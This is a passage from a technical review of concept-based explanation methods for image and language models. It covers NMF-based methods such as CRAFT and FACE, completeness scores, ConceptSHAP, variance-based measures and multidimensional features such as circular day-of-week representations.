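Sets of concept vectors that span the same space have the same fidelity, but they can differ in readability. In the earlier example, the vectors (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1) rebuilt the activation as (2, 1, 3). Their sum, (1, 1, 2), and their difference, (1, −1, 0), span the same plane. With scores of 1.5 and 0.5, they also rebuild (2, 1, 3), leaving the same remainder and producing the same logit, but the relevances change from 4 and 3 to 7.5 and −0.5.

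If the original vectors stood for "mouth" and "eyes", their sum would stand for "mouth and eyes together" and their difference for "more mouth than eyes". A user could hardly guess the second meaning from a few example images, especially as the highest-scoring images would show mouths and nothing would indicate that a negative score refers to eyes. The sum and difference are at right angles, as PCA requires, but the original vectors are not, so PCA could never return them as a pair.

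Zhang and colleagues explain their result with a similar sketch of two concepts, "mouth" and "eyes", whose values are never negative. PCA moves the origin to the mean of the data, so one end of a direction may point towards meaningless values. The k-means centres point in meaningful directions, but k-means needs many of them, and two may point in nearly the same direction and differ only in strength. NMF can represent strong and weak examples of a concept with one vector and different scores.

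*Concept-based Explanations using Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors and Decision Tree* (Mutahar and Miller, 2022) keeps ICE's non-negative concepts but replaces its weighted sum with a decision tree, which predicts through a series of if–then tests on the concepts. In the paper's human study, the tree was easier to interpret than ICE. A tree can also show how concepts combine, but it loses the simple division of the logit into relevances.

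### CRAFT: crops, sub-concepts and a new measure of importance

*CRAFT* (Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2022) kept non-negative factorisation but applied it to image crops. The method cuts random rectangular crops from all images that the network assigns to a class, whether correctly or not. It resizes the crops, runs each through the network and pools the activations into one vector per crop, so each row of V represents a crop instead of a grid location. Developers often train networks on cropped images, so crops should disturb the activations less than ACE's grey-padded segments.

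ICE's concepts do not seem to be tied to a position in the image. ICE stacks the vectors from all locations without recording where they came from, and a convolutional network applies the same filters everywhere, so similar patches of grass should get similar scores for the same concept wherever they appear. Fel and colleagues disagree, arguing that ICE would count grass at the top of an image and grass at the bottom as two concepts.

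A more substantial change is that CRAFT can factorise activations at more than one layer. In the late layers of a classifier, the activations of images from one class move closer together, which can blend several features into one concept. If a concept is hard to interpret, CRAFT takes the 10% of crops with the highest scores for it and factorises their activations at an earlier layer, which splits the concept into sub-concepts. To test whether sub-concepts are easier to interpret, Fel and colleagues asked people to find the one crop out of five that belonged to a different concept. Among 37 laypeople, accuracy rose from 61.1% for the original concepts to 67.0% for the sub-concepts (p = 0.043). Among 36 machine-learning experts, it rose from 70.2% to 74.8%, which was not significant (p = 0.18). When asked whether a crop fitted better with a sub-concept or its parent, both groups chose the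 sub-concept about three quarters of the time.

CRAFT also replaces the TCAV score with Sobol indices, which measure how much each input of a system contributes to the variation in its output. It multiplies each concept score by a random number between 0 and 1, rebuilds the activation, and records the network's output. A concept's index is the share of the output's variance that would remain, on average, if all the other random numbers were fixed. Unlike a gradient, the index accounts for large changes in a concept and for its interactions with other concepts. In a test on more than 100,000 images, Fel and colleagues removed concepts in order of importance and found that the output fell faster with the Sobol ranking than with the TCAV ranking.

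A Sobol index does not measure how much of the logit a concept explains. With a linear head and a single activation, it equals the concept's squared relevance divided by the sum of all squared relevances. Relevances of 4 and 3 give indices of 16/25 = 0.64 and 9/25 = 0.36. A concept that lowered the logit by 4 would have the same index as one that raised it by 4. The two indices add up to 1 even though the concepts explain only 7 of the 8 points, because the random numbers act on the rebuilt activation, which excludes the remainder.

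CRAFT draws a separate heatmap for each concept in an image. In one example, a network classified a photograph of an astronaut on the Moon as "shovel". The two most influential concepts were dirt and ski pants, which often appear in pictures of people shovelling snow. An ordinary heatmap of the photograph did not provide this clue to the error.

The strongest evidence for CRAFT comes from a test of whether explanations help people predict a network's output on new images. Fel and colleagues used the three scenarios that Colin and colleagues had developed for heatmaps. A score of 1 means that people who saw explanations did as well as people who saw none.

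| Scenario | CRAFT | CRAFT without heatmaps | ACE | Best ordinary heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Husky or wolf, with a biased network | 1.53 | 1.38 | 1.15 | 1.34 |
| Species of leaves | 1.15 | 1.12 | 1.05 | 1.13 |
| Kit fox or red fox | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.78 | 1.00 |

CRAFT helped a lot in the first scenario, where the task was to detect the network's bias. In the leaves scenario, it did only slightly better than the best heatmap. In the fox scenario, no method helped, and people who saw concepts did worse than those who saw no explanation.

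Others have since adopted CRAFT's way of finding concepts. *Beyond Heatmaps* (2026), for example, applies non-negative factorisation to image patches and feeds the resulting concepts into a new classifier that represents each image as a graph of concepts.

### One problem with different constraints

Fel, Boutin and colleagues (2023), in *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation*, described ACE, ICE and CRAFT as versions of dictionary learning. This is the general problem of approximating data by combining vectors from a small set, the dictionary. In ICE's notation, the dictionary is P, and every method looks for the S and P that minimise the sum of the squared entries of V − SP. Only the constraints differ:

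- k-means allows one non-zero score per row of S, and that score must be 1.
- PCA requires the concept vectors to have length 1 and to be at right angles to each other.
- NMF requires all scores and all entries of the concept vectors to be non-negative.
- A sparse autoencoder computes the scores with a small neural network and limits how many of them can be non-zero.

The common description makes it possible to compare the methods on equal terms. Fel and colleagues fitted the first three to the last layer of three networks, using ten ImageNet classes. On ResNet-50, they obtained these averages:

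| | PCA | NMF | k-means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative reconstruction error | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.66 |
| Share of scores equal to zero | 0.00 | 0.44 | 0.95 |
| Change in concepts between subsets of the images | 0.38 | 0.14 | 0.08 |

The bottom row shows a weakness of PCA, since repeating the analysis with other images of the same class could give noticeably different concepts. Another objection, from Fel and colleagues, is that PCA may not return a dog's head as a concept if it appears in every picture of the class, because it then hardly varies. PCA can also rebuild activations with negative values, which the network never produces after ReLU.

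They recommend NMF as the best compromise. On ResNet-50 it came second on each of these three measures, so the recommendation depends on how they are weighted. The reconstruction errors also deserve more attention than the paper gives them. If 0.57 is the length of the remainder relative to the length of the activations, about a third of the squared length (0.57² ≈ 0.32) lies outside the concepts. On another network, MobileNetV2, NMF's error was 0.75, which puts more than half outside. The missing share of the logit may be much smaller, but the concepts could still miss many features.

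*A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (2025) builds on the same description and interprets the non-negativity constraint geometrically. The activations that a set of concepts can rebuild with non-negative scores form a cone. For example, the vectors (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1) span a plane, but their non-negative combinations fill only a wedge of it. Their difference, (1, −1, 0), lies in the plane but outside the wedge.

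Fel and colleagues also treat a concept's importance as an attribution problem, like finding the importance of pixels in a heatmap. They proved that, for the last layer, several standard attribution methods, including Integrated Gradients, give the best possible order for adding or removing concepts. This is because, with a linear head, deleting a concept lowers the rebuilt logit by exactly the concept's relevance, so deleting the most relevant concepts first makes the logit fall fastest. ICE's product of score and weight gives the same order. The theorem applies only to concepts already in the dictionary, so it cannot be used to detect that an important one is missing.

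Since relevances apply to single images, they can also help explain individual errors. For the class "lemon", the texture of the peel was the most relevant concept in 90% of the images, and the same texture led the network to label one orange a lemon. When the most relevant concept was a pile of round yellow objects, the network classified only 40% of the images correctly.

### FACE: fitting the predictions as well

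Like k-means and PCA, NMF ignores the class weights. In the worked example, the remainder (0.5, 0.5, −0.5) contributed 1 to the logit. Any other remainder of the same length would give the same reconstruction error, but it would contribute about 2.1 if it pointed in the direction of the class weights and nothing if it were at right angles to them.

Bhusal and colleagues therefore added a second term to the factorisation. Their method, FACE, minimises

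½ ‖V − SP‖² + λ · KL(original prediction ‖ prediction from SP),

where the first part is the usual squared reconstruction error. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of class probabilities is from another and is zero if they are identical. The constant λ determines how much the predictions count relative to the activations. Otherwise FACE follows CRAFT, including the non-negative factors and the Sobol indices.

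To show that the second term is necessary, Bhusal and colleagues took images that a ResNet-34 had classified correctly and repeated the predictions with rebuilt activations. The network classified only 40% of the "Train" images correctly with CRAFT's concepts, but remained at 100% for every class tested with FACE's. For English springer spaniels, ICE and CRAFT preserved the predicted class but shifted the probabilities considerably, which a measure based only on the top class would not detect.

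The averages over ten ImageNet classes also show that lower reconstruction error does not guarantee higher fidelity. ICE had the lowest reconstruction error of the three methods, 0.296, but the highest divergence, 0.359. FACE had the highest reconstruction error, 0.497, and the lowest divergence, 0.220, with CRAFT in between at 0.451 and 0.240. FACE's lead over CRAFT in divergence is small here but much larger on MobileNetV2, where the values were 0.221 and 0.400. Some lead is expected, because FACE optimises for low divergence. FACE also did better on a measure it does not optimise directly, the loss of accuracy when the most important concepts are switched off. On ResNet-34 it scored 0.891 and CRAFT scored 0.752 (higher is better).

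Bhusal and colleagues also give a mathematical guarantee. By Pinsker's inequality, the absolute differences between the original and new class probabilities sum to at most √(2 · KL). FACE's average divergence of 0.220 gives a limit of about 0.66, so up to a third of the probability could still move to other classes. CRAFT's average of 0.240 gives a limit of 0.69. The guarantee is correct, but at these values it is too loose to distinguish the two methods.

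The new term also needs tuning. On ImageNet and COCO, a λ of just 0.00001 was enough to improve the results, but values above 1,000 made the concepts less faithful, probably because the method then gave too little weight to the activations. Using more concepts helped up to about 25, after which the gains levelled off.

FACE sometimes returns different concepts from its predecessors. For photographs of people with grey hair, CRAFT's top concept was the hair, ICE's was the forehead and FACE's was facial features. Bhusal and colleagues conclude that the network relies on facial features. They may be right, but different factorisations can preserve the same prediction and still divide the credit differently, as the two-channel example showed. Changing the hair colour in the photographs would test this more directly. They also ran no study with human participants, so we don't know whether people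 can understand FACE's concepts as easily as those of ordinary NMF.

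## Testing whether a set of concepts is sufficient

High TCAV scores do not show whether a set of concepts is sufficient, so Yeh and colleagues proposed the accuracy-based completeness score. It measures how much of the network's accuracy the best possible reconstruction of the activations could recover from the concept values alone. This makes it more permissive than ICE's fidelity, which depends on one particular way of rebuilding the activations. A set of concepts is complete if its values contain everything about the input that the prediction depends on.

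### From concept values to a score

The score applies to m concept vectors of length 1 at a chosen layer. For each location in an image, Yeh and colleagues scale the feature vector to length 1 and take its dot product with every concept vector. They set dot products below a threshold to zero, because a low value means only that the location does not resemble the concept. Finally, they scale the vector of m values at each location to length 1. An image with T locations then has T × m concept values.

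These steps already lose information. Take the feature vectors (4, 0, 0) and (2, 2, 0) and the concept vectors (1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1). After the first scaling, the feature vectors become (1, 0, 0) and (0.71, 0.71, 0), so their dot products with the concepts are (1, 0) and (0.71, 0). The last scaling turns both pairs into (1, 0), so the two locations have the same concept values even though only the second location activates the second channel.

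A learned map r then turns the concept values back into activations of the original shape. Yeh and colleagues use a small neural network with 500 hidden units for r. The original prediction head g, whose weights stay fixed, computes class scores from the rebuilt activations. Training adjusts only r, with the aim of predicting as many correct labels as possible. The completeness score is

η = (A_concepts − A_chance) / (A_model − A_chance),

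where A_concepts is the best accuracy that any map r achieves with the concept values, A_model is the accuracy of the original network, and A_chance is the accuracy of random guessing. For example, suppose that a network is right 90% of the time on 50 equally common classes, so chance is 2%. If the concept values allow 80% accuracy, the score is (80 − 2)/(90 − 2) ≈ 0.89.

Yeh and colleagues keep the original head, although training a new classifier directly on the concept values would be simpler. They do so because the score then depends on the network's own structure and weights, and because training r alone takes much less computation. Without the head, the score would measure how well the concepts predict the labels in a dataset, which they mention as a separate use.

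### XOR: when all concepts but one are worth nothing

Yeh and colleagues illustrate the score with a model that computes XOR ("exclusive or"). Its input is m bits, each 0 or 1 with equal probability, and its output is 1 if the number of ones is odd. Each bit is one concept. Someone who knows all the bits can always predict the output, so the full set has a score of 1. If one bit is missing, the output is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever the other bits are. Accuracy drops to 50%, which is chance, so the score is 0.

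Importance scores based on small changes cannot detect this. For two bits a and b, XOR equals a + b − 2ab, which is differentiable. Its derivative with respect to a is 1 − 2b, which is +1 if b is 0 and −1 if b is 1. The inputs with output 1 are (1, 0) and (0, 1), so increasing a raises the output at the first and lowers it at the second. The TCAV score of a is therefore 0.5, which in TCAV means no consistent effect. The same holds for b, although the two bits together determine the output completely.

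The example also shows that a low score is hard to interpret. With 19 of 20 bits, the score is 0, just as it would be with 19 irrelevant concepts. The score does not show how close a set is to being complete, or which concept is missing.

### Searching for a sufficient set

Yeh and colleagues also use the score's idea to discover concepts. Their method starts with m provisional concept vectors and adjusts them together with r, leaving the network unchanged. It maximises

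mean log probability of the correct label + λ₁ × (similarity of concepts to their nearest patches) − λ₂ × (similarity between concepts).

The first term is a proxy for the completeness score, which gradient methods cannot optimise directly because accuracy changes in jumps. The other two terms are meant to keep the concepts easy to interpret. The second term pulls each concept vector towards the K image patches with the most similar activations, where K is half the average class size. A user who looks at these patches should see a consistent theme. The last term pushes concept vectors apart so that they do not duplicate each other. The constants λ₁ and λ₂ set the weight of interpretability relative to prediction.

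ICE and ACE search for concepts in one class at a time. This method finds one set for all classes, so the same "grass" concept can apply to both squirrels and rabbits.

### ConceptSHAP: dividing the score among the concepts

The completeness score belongs to the whole set. To find out how much each concept contributes, Yeh and colleagues use Shapley values, a rule from game theory for dividing a group's earnings among its members. Their version, ConceptSHAP, adds the concepts one at a time, records how much the score rises when concept i joins, and averages this rise over all possible orders:

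sᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (m − |S| − 1)! / m! ] × [ η(S and i) − η(S) ],

where S runs over every set of concepts without i and |S| is its size.

In the two-bit XOR example, adding the first bit doesn't change the score, and adding the second raises it by 1. Each bit comes second in half of the orders, so each gets ½. Two copies of a concept that is sufficient by itself would also get ½ each, because whichever comes first raises the score by 1 and the other adds nothing. Equal shares can therefore mean either that both concepts are necessary or that one of them, no matter which, could be dropped.

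Shapley values are the only division with four properties:

- The shares add up to the score of the full set.
- Two concepts that always make the same difference get the same share.
- A concept that never makes a difference gets nothing.
- If two completeness scores are combined in a weighted sum, the shares combine in the same way.

The last property lets Yeh and colleagues compute a separate ConceptSHAP value for each class, using only images of that class, and average these to get the overall values. Each added concept doubles the number of subsets, so they estimate the values by regression instead of evaluating every subset.

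### Shapes, animals and film reviews

Yeh and colleagues first used artificial images for which the right concepts were known. Each image contained up to 15 kinds of shape in random colours, and a network predicted 15 yes-or-no labels. Only five of the shapes affected the labels, through rules such as "shape 2 XOR shape 3". The researchers extracted five concepts with each of five methods. Graduate students then looked at the ten nearest patches for each concept and picked the shape that the patches had in common. Each method was judged by eight of the 20 students.

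| | Correct shapes found (of 5) | Answers agreeing with the majority (of 5) | Automatic alignment score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness-aware discovery | 5.0 | 5.0 | 0.98 |
| PCA | 3.875 | 4.375 | 0.876 |
| k-means | 3.75 | 4.75 | 0.864 |
| ACE on square patches | 3.0 | 4.625 | 0.741 |
| ACE on superpixels | 2.75 | 4.75 | not computed |

The alignment score is the average accuracy with which the best-matching concept vectors detect the five relevant shapes. The other methods returned the same shape twice, mixed two shapes in one concept, or found shapes that did not affect the labels. The last error occurred because ten of the shapes were distractors and PCA and k-means had no access to the labels, which the new method was trained to predict. The result shows that information about the prediction helps to find the relevant concepts, although this task favored methods that had that information.

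The second experiment used photographs of 50 kinds of animal and an Inception-V3 network with 90% accuracy. Yeh and colleagues searched for 70 concepts and deleted one of any pair whose dot product exceeded 0.95. This left 53 concepts and removed 17 near-duplicates that remained despite the term that pushes concepts apart. The 53 concepts had higher completeness than those from any other method compared, above 0.9 for a wide range of settings. Leaving out the prediction term lowered completeness considerably. One concept showed grass and mattered for squirrels, rabbits and bobcats. Another showed an oval head with large dark eyes, shared by rabbits, squirrels and weasels. The human study covered only the artificial shapes, so we don't know how well people understand the animal concepts.

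The third experiment used a network that classifies film reviews as positive or negative, also with 90% accuracy. Each concept was a direction in the activations of ten-word passages. Four concepts reached a completeness of 0.97, which corresponds to an accuracy of about 89% (0.5 + 0.97 × 0.4). This is high for four concepts, but a network with two classes is easier to explain with few concepts than one with 50, because its decision depends on a single number, the difference between its two scores.

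Yeh and colleagues then appended five passages typical of one concept to every test review and recorded the average prediction. Before they did this, the average was 0.516 on a scale from negative to positive.

| Concept | Typical words | ConceptSHAP | Average prediction after appending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | worst, awful, waste | 0.280 | 0.103 |
| 2 | not, too, even | 0.306 | 0.364 |
| 3 | movies, character, life | 0.174 | 0.594 |
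| 4 | excellent, wonderful, perfect | 0.141 | 0.678 |

All four passages moved the prediction in the expected direction. The first concept moved it far more than the second but had the lower ConceptSHAP value. Yeh and colleagues suggest that the second concept helps to recognise mildly negative reviews, which the first would miss. ConceptSHAP evidently measures how much a concept helps to recover correct answers across the dataset, which can differ from how strongly the concept affects the output. The values also add up to about 0.90, although the first Shapley property requires a sum of 0.97. The regression estimate may account for the gap.

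### When PCA is the best answer

In an appendix, Yeh and colleagues prove that the first m PCA directions maximise a version of the completeness score that uses squared error instead of accuracy. The proof requires that the prediction head preserve all distances between activations, that the network predict every validation label perfectly, and that the input not be divided into parts. It also requires that r be linear and that the concept values be dot products without a threshold. PCA directions minimise the reconstruction error of the activations, and because the head preserves distances, they also minimise the error in the outputs.

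Yeh and colleagues rightly call these assumptions extremely stringent. A classifier's head normally reduces hundreds or thousands of channels to far fewer class scores, so it has to ignore some differences between activations. The proposition seems to be left over from an earlier stage of the work, since in another abstract of the paper they announce two definitions of completeness, both of which lead to PCA under certain assumptions.

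### True labels and flexible maps

The score compares the rebuilt predictions with the correct labels, so it can be 1 even if the concepts reproduce the network's behaviour poorly. If the network and its reconstruction are each right on 80% of the images but make their mistakes on different ones, they disagree on 40% of the images and the score is still 1. The score can exceed 1 if r learns to correct some of the network's errors. Someone who wants to know why a network makes mistakes needs an explanation that reproduces them. Kůr and colleagues therefore define completeness by comparison with the model's outputs.

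The learned map r can also make random concepts score higher than correct ones. *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* (Kumar and Ahuja, 2026) tested r on a ResNet-50 that sorts images into about 100 object classes. One explanation used the network's own class weights and should be perfect, because these weights determine the logits. The other used random concept vectors. With r trained in the usual way for classification, the rebuilt prediction matched the network's for 9.02% of images using the class weights and 97.6% using the random vectors.

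Random directions can preserve much of the information in an activation if there are enough of them, and a measure of sufficiency should then give them a high score, so the 97.6% is less absurd than it looks. It is misleading only if a reader takes "complete" to mean "explained". The 9.02% is a more serious failure. The definition refers to the best possible map, and for the perfect explanation, a suitable map should recover nearly every prediction. Training did not find it, so a measured completeness score may be far below the true one. Kumar and Ahuja's formula also gives r only the concepts of the class being scored, whereas Yeh and colleagues give it all the concepts at once, and this difference could affect both figures.

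Kumar and Ahuja mainly object that a person reading an explanation has to get from the concepts to the prediction without r, which had about a million learned parameters in their test. They also object that the score ignores the importance values shown to the user, so random values would not change it, and that it counts errors on only one class. Their alternative, SURF, uses no learned map. It multiplies each concept value by its stated importance, adds the products, and compares the result with the network's output for every class. When they applied it to concepts from Yeh and colleagues' method, half the total difference in class probabilities was 0.882 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.883 for the random explanation.

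That comparison puts ConceptSHAP at a disadvantage because its importance values were never meant to be used this way. They are shares of accuracy and do not measure how much a concept adds to a class score. A linear sum would also fail on the XOR example, where the two bits are exactly the right concepts but no weighted sum of them gives the output. Kumar and Ahuja restrict SURF to the last layer, where the head is linear and their demand for a simple sum is reasonable. Earlier layers require a nonlinear map, and it remains unclear how complicated that map can be before the concepts stop explaining the prediction.

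### Do the interpretability terms hide unreadable features?

Yeh and colleagues suggest that if a set of concepts scores as nearly complete but makes no sense to people, the network may be basing its decisions on features that are hard to explain. Their discovery method makes this finding less likely, since two of its three terms reward concepts that look coherent. They set the weights on those two terms, λ₁ and λ₂, to 0.1 for the artificial shapes and the film reviews. They raised both to 10 for the animal photographs, explaining that optimisation was harder in the deeper network and that they wanted "to ensure interpretability".

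Suppose that the network relies on an unrecognisable mixture of fur texture and image blur. The extra terms could steer the search towards clean patches of fur, and the learned map r could use correlations between fur, blur and the other concepts to recover most of the correct labels. The user would then see a readable concept and a high score, although the network uses something else. Vielhaben and colleagues object more broadly that earlier concept methods are not guaranteed to reflect the model's actual reasoning. Their completeness score compares the concepts with the class weights and needs no learned map.

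One argument for the extra terms is that many different sets of vectors can preserve the same information, as the factorisations in ICE showed, so something has to select among them. Yeh and colleagues cite earlier research which found that a method cannot recover meaningful features from data without some built-in preference. They also recommend increasing λ₁ and λ₂ only as long as completeness stays high, usually above 0.95. This safeguard works if losing relevant information lowers the score, but r can use correlations to keep the score high despite the loss. A more informative test would start with both constants at zero and report how completeness and human recognition change as the constants increase. On the artificial shapes, Yeh and colleagues found that completeness and alignment stayed above 0.93 for constants between 0.05 and 0.3, but the relevant features there were designed to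 be readable.

### Explained variance as a test of predefined concepts

In many applications, experts choose the concepts in advance and need to know whether the list is long enough. Niedermayer, Monschein and Waldhorst (2026), in *Measuring Concept Completeness for Explainability in AI-Driven Network Functions*, studied this for systems that manage computer networks. They argue that a set of concepts can recover the predictions and still cover only a small part of what the model represents. They therefore compute a score without using the predictions, by projecting the activations onto the span of the concept vectors and dividing the variance of the projections by the total variance of the activations.

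They applied it to three systems, using concept lists from earlier work with entries such as "increasing packet loss". The 16 concepts for a video-streaming system covered 13.33% of the variance, the 10 for a denial-of-service attack detector covered 12.67%, and the 8 for a congestion-control system covered 8.65%. These figures are better than they look, because the activations had 3,096 dimensions and 16 random directions would cover only about 0.5% on average. In artificial data with noise in every dimension, the score fell as the number of dimensions grew, even when the list contained every true concept.

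Niedermayer and colleagues therefore added a second score. They use PCA to keep only the strongest components of the activations and find the largest share of the variance that the concepts still cover completely. The score was about 76% for congestion control, which they call "substantial" completeness, and between 57% and 64% for the other two systems. But this score is a weak test of the concepts themselves, because eight vectors projected onto a space of eight or fewer dimensions will almost always span it, whatever they stand for. Eight random vectors would therefore get about the same score, which depends mainly on how much variance the first eight PCA components capture.

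The first score does depend on which concepts are in the list, but variance is a questionable measure of what matters to a prediction. Niedermayer and colleagues acknowledge that their approach may miss features that vary little but are critical to the decision.

Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026), in *ICON decomposition*, also measure explained variance, but they account for correlations between concepts. They focus mainly on shortcuts in medical models. For example, a classifier for brain scans may appear to use income because income is correlated with age in the test data. ICON divides the variance of a layer's activations into shares for the concepts, the outcome the model should predict, and an unexplained remainder. These shares add up to 1.

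The method first finds the weighted combination of channels and the weighted combination of concepts that vary together most strongly. It subtracts what this pair accounts for and repeats the search until a new pair adds less than 1% of the total association. Within each pair, the concept with the largest weight gets all the variance it can explain, and each later concept gets only what it adds. For example, age alone might explain 40% of the variance, income alone 30%, and both together 45%. If age has the larger weight, it gets 40% and income gets 5%. Rane and colleagues describe this as a convention, chosen to avoid false alarms, because the data cannot determine how to divide the shared 25%.

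On simulated brain images with known causes, ICON's division of importance among the concepts differed from the true one by 0.22 at the last hidden layer, on a scale from 0 to 1. The best of seven other methods differed by 0.39. Rane and colleagues also inserted a microscope-lens mark into photographs of melanomas, a type of skin cancer. For a network that had never seen the mark in training, ICON assigned the mark less than 1% of the importance in the last two layers, however closely it was correlated with melanoma in the test data. A linear probe, which predicts the concept from the activations, assigned it up to 12%. For a network that appeared to recognise binge drinkers from brain scans with 60% accuracy, sex was the main factor according to ICON. After the researchers retrained the network on data in which sex and drinking were uncorrelated, accuracy fell to 53.3%, close to the 50%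 expected from guessing.

ICON assesses sufficiency by the share of variance in a network's output that the concepts leave unexplained. In a network that estimates a person's age from a brain scan, actual age explained about 77% of the variance, 30 other concepts contributed very little, and about 22% remained unexplained. The 77% mostly reflects the network's accuracy, since its estimates accounted for 75% of the variation in people's ages. Rane and colleagues include actual age to stand in for biological features that nobody has labelled. The result is good evidence that the network does not use any of the 30 concepts as a shortcut, but it does not show which features of the scan the network uses to estimate age.

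ICON's unexplained share also combines two shortcomings, which Rane and colleagues cannot yet separate. A relevant concept may be missing from the list, or a listed concept may be related to the activations nonlinearly. The second effect can be large. In the XOR example, neither bit has any linear correlation with the output, so a linear analysis of the output with only the two bits as concepts would leave all of its variance unexplained, even though their accuracy-based completeness score is 1.

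## Why one direction may not be enough for a concept

TCAV, ACE, ICE and the completeness-aware method of Yeh and colleagues all represent each concept with a single vector. If the network spreads a concept over several directions, that vector captures only part of it. The rest either stays in the remainder, even though the concept is on the list, or shows up as a seemingly different concept.

### Four linear forms of a concept

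Vielhaben and colleagues distinguish four linear forms a concept can take, each of which includes the narrower ones. In the narrowest, a concept is a single neuron, or a single channel in a convolutional layer. Network Dissection, a 2017 method that matches single neurons with labelled concepts, uses this form, and so do Achtibat and colleagues. PCA allows directions that mix several channels but requires them to be orthogonal. TCAV and most discovery methods drop that requirement. Vielhaben and colleagues' own method, multi-dimensional concept discovery (MCD), lets a concept be a subspace of any dimension and finds these subspaces by clustering feature vectors.

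| What counts as a concept | Example with three channels | Methods |
|---|---|---|
| One neuron | (0, 1, 0) | Network Dissection, Achtibat and colleagues |
| One of a set of orthogonal directions | (0.6, 0.8, 0), alongside (−0.8, 0.6, 0) | ICE with PCA |
| Any direction | (0.6, 0.8, 0), alongside (1, 0, 0) | TCAV, ACE, ICE with NMF or k-means, CRAFT, FACE, Yeh and colleagues |
| A subspace | All weighted sums of (1, 0, 0) and (0.6, 0.8, 0) | MCD |

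A single vector can represent only how strongly a concept is present, while a subspace of two or more dimensions can also represent which form the concept takes. For example, the activations (3, 1, 0) and (1, 3, 0) lie in the same plane and have the same length but different directions, so they can represent two forms of a concept at equal strength.

Vielhaben and colleagues argue that a concept needs no form more general than a subspace just before a linear head, because linear operations cannot make use of curved structure. They find the idea of curved shapes in earlier layers interesting but do not pursue it.

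### Related concepts are not at right angles

A network need not represent related properties by orthogonal directions. Suppose it represents a dog's head by (1, 0, 0) and its fur by (0.6, 0.8, 0). If a method with orthogonal directions assigns (1, 0, 0) to the head, its only other direction in this plane is (0, 1, 0). A patch of pure fur then scores 0.8 on the "fur" direction and 0.6 on the "head" direction, although it contains no head. Vielhaben and colleagues show a photograph of a golden retriever in which two methods with orthogonal concepts assigned the head and the fur to the same concept, while MCD separated them.

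The restriction to orthogonal directions affects unrelated concepts much less. In a layer with 2,048 channels, two random directions of length 1 typically have a dot product of only about 0.02, so they are already almost orthogonal. Orthogonality is therefore weak evidence that a network represents two concepts separately. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers reported that independent concepts in language models were orthogonal, and how others then weakened the claim by pointing out that random concepts are nearly orthogonal too.

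The overlap of related concepts is a reason not to require their directions to be orthogonal, but it doesn't mean that any one concept needs more than one direction. ACE or non-negative factorisation could in principle return both (1, 0, 0) and (0.6, 0.8, 0), which are not orthogonal.

### One concept split into several

A more general problem arises when one concept varies in several ways. Suppose a wheel seen from the side gives the activation (2, 0, 0), a wheel seen from the front gives (0, 2, 0), and views in between give mixtures. The best compromise is the direction halfway between them, (0.71, 0.71, 0), but it captures only half the squared length of the side and front views. A method limited to single directions must add another vector to recover the rest, so the user sees two concepts where the network may have one. Vielhaben and colleagues suspect that this happened in their tests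 of ICE with PCA, where many concepts were only weakly active in the test images.

Limiting how many concepts can be active at once can also cause a method to split one concept into several. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) explains this for sparse autoencoders and activations that lie on a circle. Two vectors are enough to span the circle's plane, but nearly every point on the circle needs both. Since training penalises each non-zero score, a sparse autoencoder is likely to learn many vectors instead, each covering a short arc.

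Sometimes the direction changes with the value it is supposed to measure. Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Beliefs*, studied how language models represent their estimates of a distribution's mean and spread. To read the mean, a linear probe needed a direction that rotated as the mean changed, so the probe required at least two dimensions.

### When a feature is irreducible

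Splitting a feature into single directions does no harm if each direction encodes a separate property. For example, a plane that encodes the latitude and longitude of places is easier to understand as two directions. Engels and colleagues therefore looked for features that cannot be split into separate properties. They studied language models, which predict the next token (a word or part of a word) and have one activation vector per token at each layer.

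Their definition concerns how a feature's values are distributed over the inputs on which it is active. A feature with several dimensions is reducible if some rotation and shift of its coordinates divides them into two parts, a and b, that meet at least one of these conditions:

- **Separable:** p(a, b) = p(a) p(b). The parts are statistically independent, so knowing one reveals nothing about the other. Latitude and longitude are the standard example.
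- **Mixture:** the distribution is a sum of two that do not overlap, and in one of them b is always zero. A representation with one direction for each breed of dog is a mixture, since no dog activates two of them at once.

A two-dimensional feature is irreducible if no rotation and shift can split it into independent coordinates or show that it is a mixture with one part lying on a line. Points spread evenly around a circle are an example. When the horizontal coordinate is at its maximum, the vertical one must be zero, so the two are not independent, and rotating the circle doesn't change this. The points aren't such a mixture either, because a straight line meets a circle in at most two points.

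Real activations never satisfy such conditions exactly, so Engels and colleagues measure how closely they do. The separability index is the smallest amount of information that the two parts share under any rotation. The mixture index is the largest share of points that fit into a narrow band around a straight line. An irreducible feature has a high separability index and a low mixture index. In GPT-2, an early language model, they examined 1,000 groups of similar directions from a sparse autoencoder. In three of the groups, the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century each lay in order around a circle. These groups ranked 9th, 28th and 15th on a combination of the two indices.

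### Changing the day inside the model

The indices describe only the shape of the activations, so Engels and colleagues also tested whether language models use the circles to answer questions such as "Two days from Monday is". Of 49 prompts about days and 144 about months, Llama 3 8B answered 29 and 143 correctly, and Mistral 7B answered 31 and 125. GPT-2 answered only 8 and 10, although it has the circles too.

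The intervention on the two larger models had four steps:

1. Take the activations at the token that names the day and reduce them to their first five PCA components.
2. Fit a linear map from these components to a circle, so that day number d lands at (cos 2πd/7, sin 2πd/7).
3. For a prompt about Monday, for example, replace the point on the circle with the point for another day. Set the rest of the activation to its average over all prompts, so that the model cannot fall back on other traces of "Monday".
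4. Compare the logit of the original answer with the logit of the answer that would be correct for the new day.

Repeating this for every alternative day and month gave 294 interventions for days and 1,584 for months. In the early layers, changing the two coordinates had almost the same effect as replacing the whole activation. At layer 8 of Mistral, the logit of the new answer exceeded that of the original answer by an average of 2.58 with the fitted circle and 2.01 with the plane that Engels and colleagues had found through a sparse autoencoder. The plane also worked at layer 6, with a margin of 2.32, but the circle fitted at layer 8 had practically no effect at layer 6. The effect faded around layers 15 to 17, where the model copies the day to the last token of the prompt.

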